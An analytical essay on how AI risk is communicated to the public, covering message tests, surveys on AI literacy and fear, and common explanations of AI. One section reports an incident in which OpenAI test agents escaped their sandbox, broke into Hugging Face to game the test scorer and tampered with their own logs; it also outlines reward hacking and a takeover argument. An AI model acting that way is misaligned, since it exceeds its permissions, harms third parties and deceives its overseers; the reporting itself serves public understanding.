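A ranking shows which message people find most compelling, which may not be the one that changes them most. Suppose 40 in 100 people would already sign a petition about AI and jobs, and reading a message about jobs raises that to 42. Suppose only 5 in 100 would sign one about extinction, and a message about extinction raises that to 15. Most people asked to choose between the two messages would pick the one about jobs, even though the one about extinction added five times as many signatures.

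These figures are invented, but the first half of the example is plausible. In a survey by Anthropic, which has its own interest in how the public sees AI, job loss was the most common fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). A message about jobs may rank high because it repeats what people already think. That could still make it useful, for instance in getting worried people to attend a meeting. But to find out how much a message changes people's views, researchers would have to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who had not seen it.

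The method also depends on people knowing what would move them to act, and they are often wrong about this. Battiston and colleagues found that far fewer people signed a petition than had said they would.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give another reason for doubt. People cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs, the top-ranked theme, could therefore lead listeners to retrain rather than contact their senator. On the theme of children, participants brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. All three messages on that theme did about equally well, so the choice of wording matters less there.

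All six themes were dangers. Nobody saw a message that explained how a language model produces its answers or why it makes things up, so the test doesn't show whether explanation would have done better or worse than any of the warnings. Its ranking also applies to only one goal, political action.

The researchers also had a stake in the order of the messages, since they want campaigners to put present harms first. The Seismic Foundation produced the paper with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, according to the summary by Trippenbach and colleagues. But the researchers also take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and would presumably have been glad to find that people respond to warnings about it.

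### Choosing an audience

The paper also advises campaigners whom to talk to first, based on a separate June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents marked where they stood between the two opposed statements in each of fifteen pairs, and a computer program sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups. The foundation picked out five groups that were worried about some aspect of AI and likely to take part in civic life, and the paper concentrates on two of them.

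The foundation calls the first group Tech-Positive Urbanites and estimates that there are 20 million of them in the five countries. They use AI a lot and trust it more than most people do with tasks such as managing their money. But they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The second group, the World Guardians, numbers about 31 million and is somewhat older, better off and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs and worry more about AI's effects on society, including its use in warfare (57%) and political decisions (54%).

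Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* presents the survey as evidence that concern about AI is close to becoming mainstream. The survey does show that some worried people also vote, protest and sign petitions. But the foundation sorted people into these groups four months before the message test, which used different respondents. It is an inference, based on what the two groups said worried them, that they would respond especially well to messages about jobs and relationships. This is not the obvious inference for the World Guardians, who worry about wars and future generations and so might respond well to a warning about catastrophe.

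### Listening to a script with a dial

Companies that test political messages also use dial tests, in which each participant listens to a script and turns a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much she agrees with it or likes it at that moment. Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group* explains that the equipment reads every dial once a second, so the moderator can note the group's average at the end of each sentence and then ask people why it rose or fell. This is a good way to find the weak sentence in a speech, but it does not show whether participants' beliefs changed or whether they would agree with the same sentence a week later.

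Engagious, which calls itself a "research and message refinement consultancy" in its *Swing Voter Project*, used the method on AI in the summer of 2026. It ran four groups (conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women) on 28 and 29 July, and another round on 13 and 20 August. Participants heard a script in favour of safety rules and an opposing one in favour of rapid progress. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or give the scores or the number of participants. The groups were probably small, since two others that the company ran with a partner in May had 12 voters in total, according to NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to* (2026). At that size, each round would have had about 24 people.

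The consultants recommend a script in four stages:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, for which they use the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, or AI becomes a threat by itself.
4. Things the government can do, such as testing AI systems for risks, making companies report worrying incidents and requiring a way to switch a system off in a crisis.

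Before the first round, they expected that listeners would need to hear about present concerns before considering a catastrophe, but the third stage proved harder than they expected. In July the script argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of the danger. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The 2023 statement on extinction relied on the same kind of authority.

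For the August round, Engagious dropped the three executives and described the Hugging Face attack in simple terms. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The consultants report a "sizable persuasive effect" and say listeners no longer treated warnings of future catastrophe as fearmongering. Several participants compared the attack to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The new script had encouraged such comparisons with an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

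The result is plausible and fits the finding from health research that people respond more to a danger they think can reach them. But besides swapping the executives for the attack, Engagious added a mention of Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI is making people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing". The first claim had failed because people who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber, and the new one did much better. With so many changes at once and a few dozen listeners at most, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the attack. The effect may also depend on how a speaker tells the story. A listener who heard Mitchell's version, which blames OpenAI's staff, might have been angry with the company and no more afraid of AI.

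The opposing script did badly throughout. Participants did not believe that AI would work wonders for health, food and the economy, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found a similar lack of enthusiasm in a poll of American voters. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral duty, while 31% disagreed. Neither test included a sober explanation of what AI can and cannot do, so the warning was the only alternative for people who disliked the promises.

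### Can a catastrophe be made believable?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk does not work as a theme for engaging the public, while Engagious concludes that listeners will take catastrophe seriously if the speaker prepares them for it. The findings conflict less than the conclusions do, because the two tests presented catastrophe differently. The MaxDiff test used short, standalone messages about extinction, which competed with messages about jobs and children. In the dial test, catastrophe was part of a longer argument and did not compete with other messages. People could easily finish the script thinking a catastrophe is plausible and still say that losing their job is a better reason to sign a petition. The MaxDiff test also took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so its messages could not point to such an incident.

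Both groups of researchers advise starting with present harms, and Wilson's most successful text started with incidents that had already happened. But none of them tested the order itself. Engagious did not try a script that opened with catastrophe and ended with jobs, and Wilson's least successful text also mentioned the threats from Bing. A simple experiment could test the order by giving one group the stages in the recommended order, a second group the same stages in reverse, and a third group no script.

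A fourth group whose script left out the catastrophe would be worth adding. In the July round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and in August some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them, but neither objection had much to do with how dangerous AI might become. If the same is true of the wider public, a campaigner who wants incident reports and safety tests could win support by talking about jobs and children. She would need to convince people of the larger danger only if she wanted a policy that makes little sense without it, such as a halt to the development of more powerful systems.

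## Surveys on whether knowing more about AI goes with less fear

If explaining AI calms people, those who already understand it should be less afraid than those who don't. Surveys can check this, but their results so far conflict. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Crockett and colleagues compared computer science students with the general public and concluded that education raises trust in AI and lowers perceived risk. Novozhilova and colleagues also found that people familiar with AI trusted it more. But Lee and colleagues found that people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier.

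The surveys may conflict partly because researchers measure knowledge in different ways. They can test people, ask them to rate their own knowledge, or ask how often they use AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know how it works, and someone who feels well informed may do badly on a test.

### Low scorers who are keen to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI tended to be more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. In each of four groups asked to predict the result, between 64% and 74% thought that people who understand AI would be the keenest to use it. When 36 executives at a European insurance company were asked which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose the knowledgeable ones.

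The first compared 27 countries. Tully and colleagues measured literacy with an index of AI "talent", based on data such as job titles, online programming activity and coursework. They measured willingness to use AI with an Ipsos poll that asked, for example, whether AI products make life easier. Where the talent score was twice as high, the share of people giving favourable answers was about 6 percentage points lower, or a little under 4 after adjustment for life expectancy, schooling and income. But a country can have many programmers and a public that knows little about AI, so this is weak evidence about individuals.

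The other six studies tested individuals. Three used 25 multiple-choice questions on where AI is used, how it works, good practice and regulation, and three used 17 questions that Claude and ChatGPT wrote from a published list of what an AI-literate person should know. People with lower scores were more willing to have a chatbot help with their university assignments. They also reported using AI more often over the previous six months, and more strongly preferred AI to a human for tasks such as making up a funny story.

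Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. In the study that tested the first part of this idea on a broad sample of Americans, the sense of magic accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between low scores and willingness to use AI. If the idea is right, the link should also disappear when a task seems to need no human qualities. In the last study, the researchers randomly assigned people to consider either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, or tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. Low scorers were keener on AI than high scorers for the first kind of task but less keen for the second.

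Careless answers could explain part of the pattern. In the study of past use, average use was only about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a participant who clicked at random would have looked like a heavy user who knew very little. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, but these catch only some careless participants.

### Willing to use it and afraid of it

One of the seven studies also measured fear. Its 1,000 participants took the 17-question test and said how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or take away their humanity or their ability to connect with each other. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how these fears would differ, on average, for someone who got five more questions right. Five questions is a large gap, since most people scored between 10 and 15.

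| What people rated, from 1 to 7 | Difference with five more correct answers |
|---|---|
| Willingness to use AI and trust in companies that use it | −0.20 |
| AI seems magical | −0.65 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.70 |
| AI is capable of tasks such as driving a car | +0.35 |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | −0.45 |

People who knew more about AI were less afraid of it, as those who want to explain AI would hope, but differences in test scores account for only about 1% of the variation in fear. Low scorers also thought AI less capable, and in a follow-up to another study, low scorers considered it less ethical to use AI for a range of tasks. Even so, low scorers were more willing to use AI.

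Willingness to use AI and lack of fear are therefore different outcomes. An office worker may rely on a chatbot because it saves him an hour a day and still dread what AI will do to his children's prospects. His colleague may dismiss talk of extinction but refuse to use a chatbot because it makes things up. A campaigner who frightens people about AI's future cannot assume that they will be more careful with its answers. Likewise, if a teacher's pupils use AI less, they have not necessarily become more afraid of it.

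### Frequent users and well-informed people

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. They measured exposure by asking how often people encountered AI systems and how often they encountered news or stories about AI. Their measure of perceived risk combined four ratings, one for extinction and three for harm to the respondent, other Americans and future generations. People with more exposure saw slightly less risk (r = −0.11) and trusted AI technologies considerably more (r = 0.49).

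This seems to clash with Tully and colleagues' findings, but weak correlations can all hold at once. Frequent users can be less afraid on average even though people who know little use AI more and are more afraid. Many frequent users know a lot, and many people who know little hardly use AI. The link between exposure and lower fear may come mostly from one kind of user, and the link between knowing little and using AI from another. The exposure measure also combines using AI with reading about it, which could affect people quite differently.

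Self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for a test, as the French school study suggested. If people who call themselves knowledgeable report less fear in a survey, this may show only that confident people are less afraid.

In Bullock and colleagues' data, people who saw more risk in AI were much more likely to support slowing it down or banning its most advanced forms, even after accounting for trust, income, education and other differences. Education by itself made no difference to either preference. More exposure went with less support for a slowdown but not with less support for bans. Knowledge may not protect people from alarming messages. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Battiston and colleagues, however, found no significant difference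 between people who knew more about how chatbots work and those who knew less.

### Experts and the public

Experts know far more about AI than any short lesson could teach. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compares their views with the public's. It uses 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had been authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences.

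| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Very worried about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very worried about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Very worried about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Very worried about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
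| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Experts were much less worried than the public about jobs and human relationships, but just as worried about false information and bias. Most explanations of how AI works cover those two failures, and the people who understand them best still worry about them. Despite their optimism about AI, experts were also nearly as likely as the public to worry about weak regulation. They were more pessimistic about some jobs, with 62% expecting AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

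The gap between experts and the public may have little to do with knowledge. People who are excited about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and those who work for AI companies have a financial reason to think well of those companies. Among experts at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Views also differed by sex, with 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts thinking AI would be good for the country. McClain and colleagues could not weight the expert sample to match the whole field, because there are no reliable figures on who works in it, so the percentages describe only the experts who answered.

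Brauner and colleagues similarly compared 119 academic experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts generally thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The groups nearly agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but differed over letting AI decide legal cases or make political decisions.

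Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a development's overall value. Teaching may not close that part of the gap, because two people can agree on how often an AI judge would make mistakes and still disagree on whether faster trials would be worth them. Brauner and colleagues mention an earlier study of nanotechnology in which differences between experts and the public also reflected both values and knowledge.

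### Researchers who think extinction is possible

People can be optimistic about AI in general and still be seriously concerned about the worst case. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, which the group's *FAQ* dates to 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues and were a much broader group than safety campaigners. On one question about the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power, their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Kestin and Soares adapted that question for their Harvard poll.

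AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, 1,489 researchers answered the extinction question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median doubled, but the mean rose by less than two points. People tend to give round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next.

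The researchers disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey, reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. It concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar split among 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

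If people who know how AI systems are trained disagree this much, an ordinary explanation of how a chatbot works will not be enough for the public to judge how much to worry about extinction. The researchers are not necessarily good at estimating the risk either, since someone can build a system without being able to forecast its effects on civilisation.

The average may also be too high. SMARTmania reports that only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential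 risk. But even if the true median were 1%, it would be strange to call the researchers unconcerned, given what is at stake.

Other surveys also find concern among experts, though not always about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of these had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

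### Naming a risk

Dietterich objects that the question affects the answer. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, show how large such effects might be. They surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students of computer science or data science at one American university. Respondents first rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as privacy and bias, from 1 to 5. They then read 10 descriptions of AI products, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits, and rated the risk in each without being told what the danger was.

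Concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 3.10 for the scenarios. The paper also gives the second figure as 2.98, which is the average of the ten scenario ratings, so the gap is probably somewhat wider. Concern about privacy was 3.98 when the survey named it but 3.14 in the smart-home assistant scenario.

Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that students know about the risks in theory but fail to spot them in practice. They may be right, and that would be a good reason to teach with realistic cases instead of lists of dangers. But the two questions differed in scope. A student asked about privacy can consider every way AI might invade it, including mass surveillance, whereas the scenario covers only one device in one home, so it could be sensible to rate the device lower.

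The computer science students were more concerned about the named risks than students outside computing and data science, averaging about 4.0 compared with 3.1. They were also more willing to adopt the products. High scorers in Tully and colleagues' studies, by contrast, showed less fear and less willingness to use AI. The student study did not test knowledge, and its comparison group had only 23 people, so it cannot overturn the larger studies. It does show why survey results may depend on whether people are asked about "AI risks" or about a product they might buy.

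### What a correlation leaves open

None of these surveys changed what anybody knew, so something else, such as income, could explain a link between knowledge and fear. Suppose 100 well-paid people and 100 badly paid people answer questions about AI. Of the well-paid, 80 know how a chatbot works, and 30% fear AI whether they know or not. Of the badly paid, only 20 know, and 60% fear AI whether they know or not. Overall, 36% of those who know how a chatbot works are afraid, compared with 54% of those who don't. In this example, the gap comes entirely from pay, perhaps because the well-paid have had more time to learn about AI and have less to lose if it takes their jobs.

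Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar incomes, ages and schooling. Tully and colleagues report that their results on willingness to use AI held up when they adjusted for the demographic details they had collected. Their result on fear comes from a simpler analysis without these adjustments. General knowledge may also matter, since people in one study who did well on the AI test also tended to do well on questions about history, biology, geography and literature.

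Fear can also lead people to learn about AI. A mother who hears that a teenager killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot may spend the weekend reading about how chatbots work. A survey the following week would count her as well informed and worried, even if the reading had calmed her a little. If enough respondents were like her, the results could hide a calming effect of explanation, or make it look as if learning about AI frightens people.

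Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they measured AI literacy without changing it, and call for experiments on how teaching affects willingness to use AI. They still warn companies and governments that demystifying AI could make people less willing to use it. That would follow only if teaching people about AI gave them the attitudes of those who already understand it. Many of those people chose to learn about AI, and pupils who are required to may react differently.

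## Whether the explanations and the warnings are accurate

Most of the studies so far measured how a message affected its audience, and a false message can calm or alarm people as well as a true one. Four explanations of AI come up often: it only predicts the next word, it is not conscious, people control it at every stage, and it cannot do some particular task. Each contains some truth but leaves out something that matters more in late 2026 than it did a few years ago.

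### "It only predicts the next word"

This describes how training begins. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training software then checks which word actually came next and computes a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

A model that gave the right word a 90% probability gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 1% gets a penalty of about 4.6. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a vast amount of text.

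Training then continues with example answers and scores, the later stages that players of LLMimic acted out. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these stages change the same weights rather than adding a filter on top of a neutral word predictor. The model still produces one word at a time, but it now favours words that lead to a high score over words that usually follow in ordinary text. Boris the Brave (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, considers this the biggest flaw in the usual description, because pretraining alone produces fairly weak models.

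The description also leaves out what companies build around the model. In an agent, ordinary software treats some of the model's text as commands, carries them out and adds the results to the next prompt. By repeating this loop, a system that only predicts the next word can search files, write programs or break into another company's servers. The China Daily commentator left out this loop when concluding from word prediction that the technology is "not inherently dangerous".

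There is evidence that some models look ahead, although some people also infer that they cannot. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined the internals of a family of open models and found that some already represented a word such as "accountant" before writing it, which made them write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, though even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, could change a rhyme by altering a model's internal state at the end of the previous line, even in fairly small models.

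The word "only" is the weakest part of the explanation. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a dispute between people who credit the models with human-like abilities and people who see shallow pattern matching. Someone who says "only" has taken a side, perhaps without noticing.

The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. This definition has a similar gap, because it does not prepare people for systems that take actions. The institute's researchers say they wanted a simple starting point, and the definition leaves out little about the scoring systems that worry them most, such as those used in policing and welfare.

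### "It isn't conscious, so it can't take over"

Nobody has shown that today's AI systems are conscious. A chatbot's fluent talk about its feelings is poor evidence, since it learned to write from people who have feelings. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine either, so a flat denial claims more than anyone knows. But the answer makes little difference to the argument for a takeover, which runs roughly like this:

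1. Developers train a very capable system that acts to bring about some result.
2. The result differs from the one they intended.
3. Almost any result is easier to bring about with more money, computing power and access, and harder once people have switched the system off.
4. The system is capable enough to get those things and to stop people from switching it off.

None of the steps involves feelings or awareness. A chess program defends its king without caring about it, and in 1997 one played well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, calls the question of sentience "completely irrelevant" to the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about a system that can detect when people are watching it and behaves differently when they are not, which it could do without any inner experience.

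The best-known advocates of the extinction warning, Yudkowsky and Soares, do not rely on AI being conscious. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, on the website for their book, they say that artificial intelligence probably does not require consciousness. Telling them that AI is not conscious therefore gives them no reason to change their minds. Some people in FrameWorks' discussion groups seemed reassured by this statement, but it addresses a different worry, that a machine might become conscious and turn on its makers.

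A proper answer would dispute one of the four steps. A sceptic might argue that training does not produce systems with lasting aims of their own, or that people will notice and correct a bad aim long before a system is powerful enough to resist them. Both objections are serious and would apply even if AI were conscious.

### "People control it at every stage"

FrameWorks' researchers want the public to know that people choose an AI system's training data, decide what to reward, test the results and put the system to use. One of their sample messages adds that "humans are required to interpret AI results and put them to use". That is true of a risk score that a social worker reads before deciding about a family, but it was not true of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face four months after FrameWorks published the message.

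In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, without permission to use the internet or contact one another. To measure their full ability, it left out many of its usual safeguards. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving one another messages in a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of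 them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, whose servers they entered between 11 and 13 July.

The agents spent most of this effort trying to fool the program that scored the test. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but a public paper about the test suggested that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

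No person ordered the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as "dangerous actions that no human directed". People did have several chances to prevent it, as the company's technical report on the incident shows:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
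| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over the software service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | The company resumed its hacking tests |
| 19 July | A new alert led to a wider investigation |
| 20 July | Staff connected the agents with the attack on Hugging Face and began to contain them |

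By 20 July the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's staff could stop the agents, and did so once they understood what was happening, but that power was of little use until then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the company's failure to act on the warning signs, and the dates support this. People were involved at every stage and responsible for the outcome, but for about two weeks in July they did not control it.

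The record supports much of Melanie Mitchell's account of the hack. OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards. In tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it normally puts around ChatGPT could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. It also says its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, with hindsight, but the results fit Mitchell's view that people could have prevented the attack.

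Her remark about a route to the internet left open by mistake is less accurate. The software service was deliberately connected to the internet so that it could download packages. The agents found flaws in the service that its makers had not known about, and used them to get unrestricted internet access. Staff had closed the earlier routes on 5 and 6 July, and agents found a new one within days.

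Some of the more alarming accounts are inaccurate too. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had explored the company's systems rather cautiously. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tampered with the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the tampering consisted of small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about tricking the automated scorer rather than hiding from their makers.

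Many of the agents wrote that the attack fell outside their task, then joined it anyway. A few refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". These passages are hard to reconcile with the explanation that the software merely did what OpenAI had asked.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and the company could remove non-public details from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

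### "It can't do that"

People who explain AI like to use a task it fails at, since an example is easier to remember than a principle, but such examples go out of date quickly. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in models trained to write out their reasoning when puzzles passed a certain difficulty. Many readers took this to mean that the models could not reason. The following month, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

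The good result in the Olympiad contradicts the popular conclusion that models could not solve hard, many-step problems, but it does not refute the bad result on Apple's puzzles. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, though he gives no figures and has an obvious interest in saying so.

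Another example comes from academic publishing. On 1 April 2026 the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science still told authors in their policies that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The next month an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The policies' wording is vague enough that someone could reply that this was not *human* creativity. Lin objects to the wording for this reason, and would rather ask how reliably a system performs a particular task.

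Both policies also warned that a model may have no information about events after its training ended. This is still true of a model by itself, but many products now search the web before answering. Searching has its own problems, as the women who looked up the false football player found out.

Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted, has persisted for at least ten years. In an old example from OpenAI, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that reward hacking is present in "all current frontier LLMs", meaning the most advanced language models. OpenAI patches most of the cases it finds, but more capable models find more complicated hacks.

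The July incident also involved plain mistakes. Hundreds of agents that were capable enough to find unknown flaws in commercial software worked for days under a false assumption about how OpenAI would score them. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they used one of OpenAI's best models to search for tampering. The model missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues call the AI agents that helped them "often-unreliable".

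It is safer to explain a limit by giving the system's name, the date of the test and the failure rate. "In tests last spring, this chatbot got one in ten of these questions wrong" will also go out of date, but readers can see when it has. They are less likely to feel deceived when a newer model gets the questions right.

### What could show a warning wrong

Warnings about extinction come in several forms, and some are much easier to check than others.

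| Kind of claim | Example | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI could cause human extinction | A demonstration that some necessary step cannot happen |
| Probability | The chance within ten years is over 10% | No single outcome, though a bad argument or a poor forecasting record would count against it |
| Dated prediction | AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2030 | People being alive in 2031 |

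The third example is invented, because prominent people rarely say anything so definite. As Ball quotes him, Jacob Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. This is mostly a claim about what other people believe, which a survey could test, and the word "could" makes the belief itself one about possibility. Given how widely AI researchers' estimates differ, "some of the people building AI" would have been more accurate.

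Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is harder to test than it sounds. Suppose a reader cannot decide between Hubinger, whose figure we can round to 10%, and a sceptic who says 0.1%, and gives each an even chance of being right. Ten years pass and humanity is still here. Hubinger's figure gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the sceptic's gave it 99.9%, so the chance that Hubinger was right is now

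0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

It has fallen by only three points. If humanity did not survive, nobody would be left to do the calculation. Experience can therefore be only weak evidence against a forecast of extinction, and can never confirm it in time. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the interviewer replied, "Wow. Oh my god," but asking where the figure came from would have been more useful.

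The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a different kind of claim, a conditional prediction. The only direct test would be to build the machine, which its authors want nobody to do. They state the prediction with a certainty that the evidence does not support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Her conclusion is consistent with saying that extinction is possible or that it is unlikely, but not with saying that "everyone dies" or that the risk is "absurd".

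Shorter forecasts by the same people can also be checked. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI did become good at reading some kinds of scans, but hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists long after 2021. Elon Musk wrote in November 2014 that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. Both deadlines have passed, but he named no specific event, so his supporters and critics can still disagree about whether he was right.

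Two forecasts are far too few to establish a success rate, and someone who was wrong about radiologists could still be right about extinction. But these forecasts are a reason to give less weight to a speaker's confidence about dates. This also applies to reassuring forecasts, such as the advice to tell farmers that superintelligence will not arrive in their lifetime.

### Documented harms and undocumented ones

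Critics of the extinction warning often reply that AI's present failures are documented, while extinction is speculative. Journalists can check the court cases about chatbots and suicide and talk to known victims of AI-assisted fraud, and regulators can act on these harms. The critics are right about this difference, and a speaker who mentions documented and conjectured harms in the same sentence and the same tone misleads people about how much is known.

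Those who warn of extinction answer that proof would come too late. People can learn from a bad welfare algorithm and repair it, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies this reasoning to an intelligence explosion, arguing that it might never happen but that nobody can prudently rule it out. A Brookings commentary makes a related argument against waiting for AI to become conscious before treating the danger as real.

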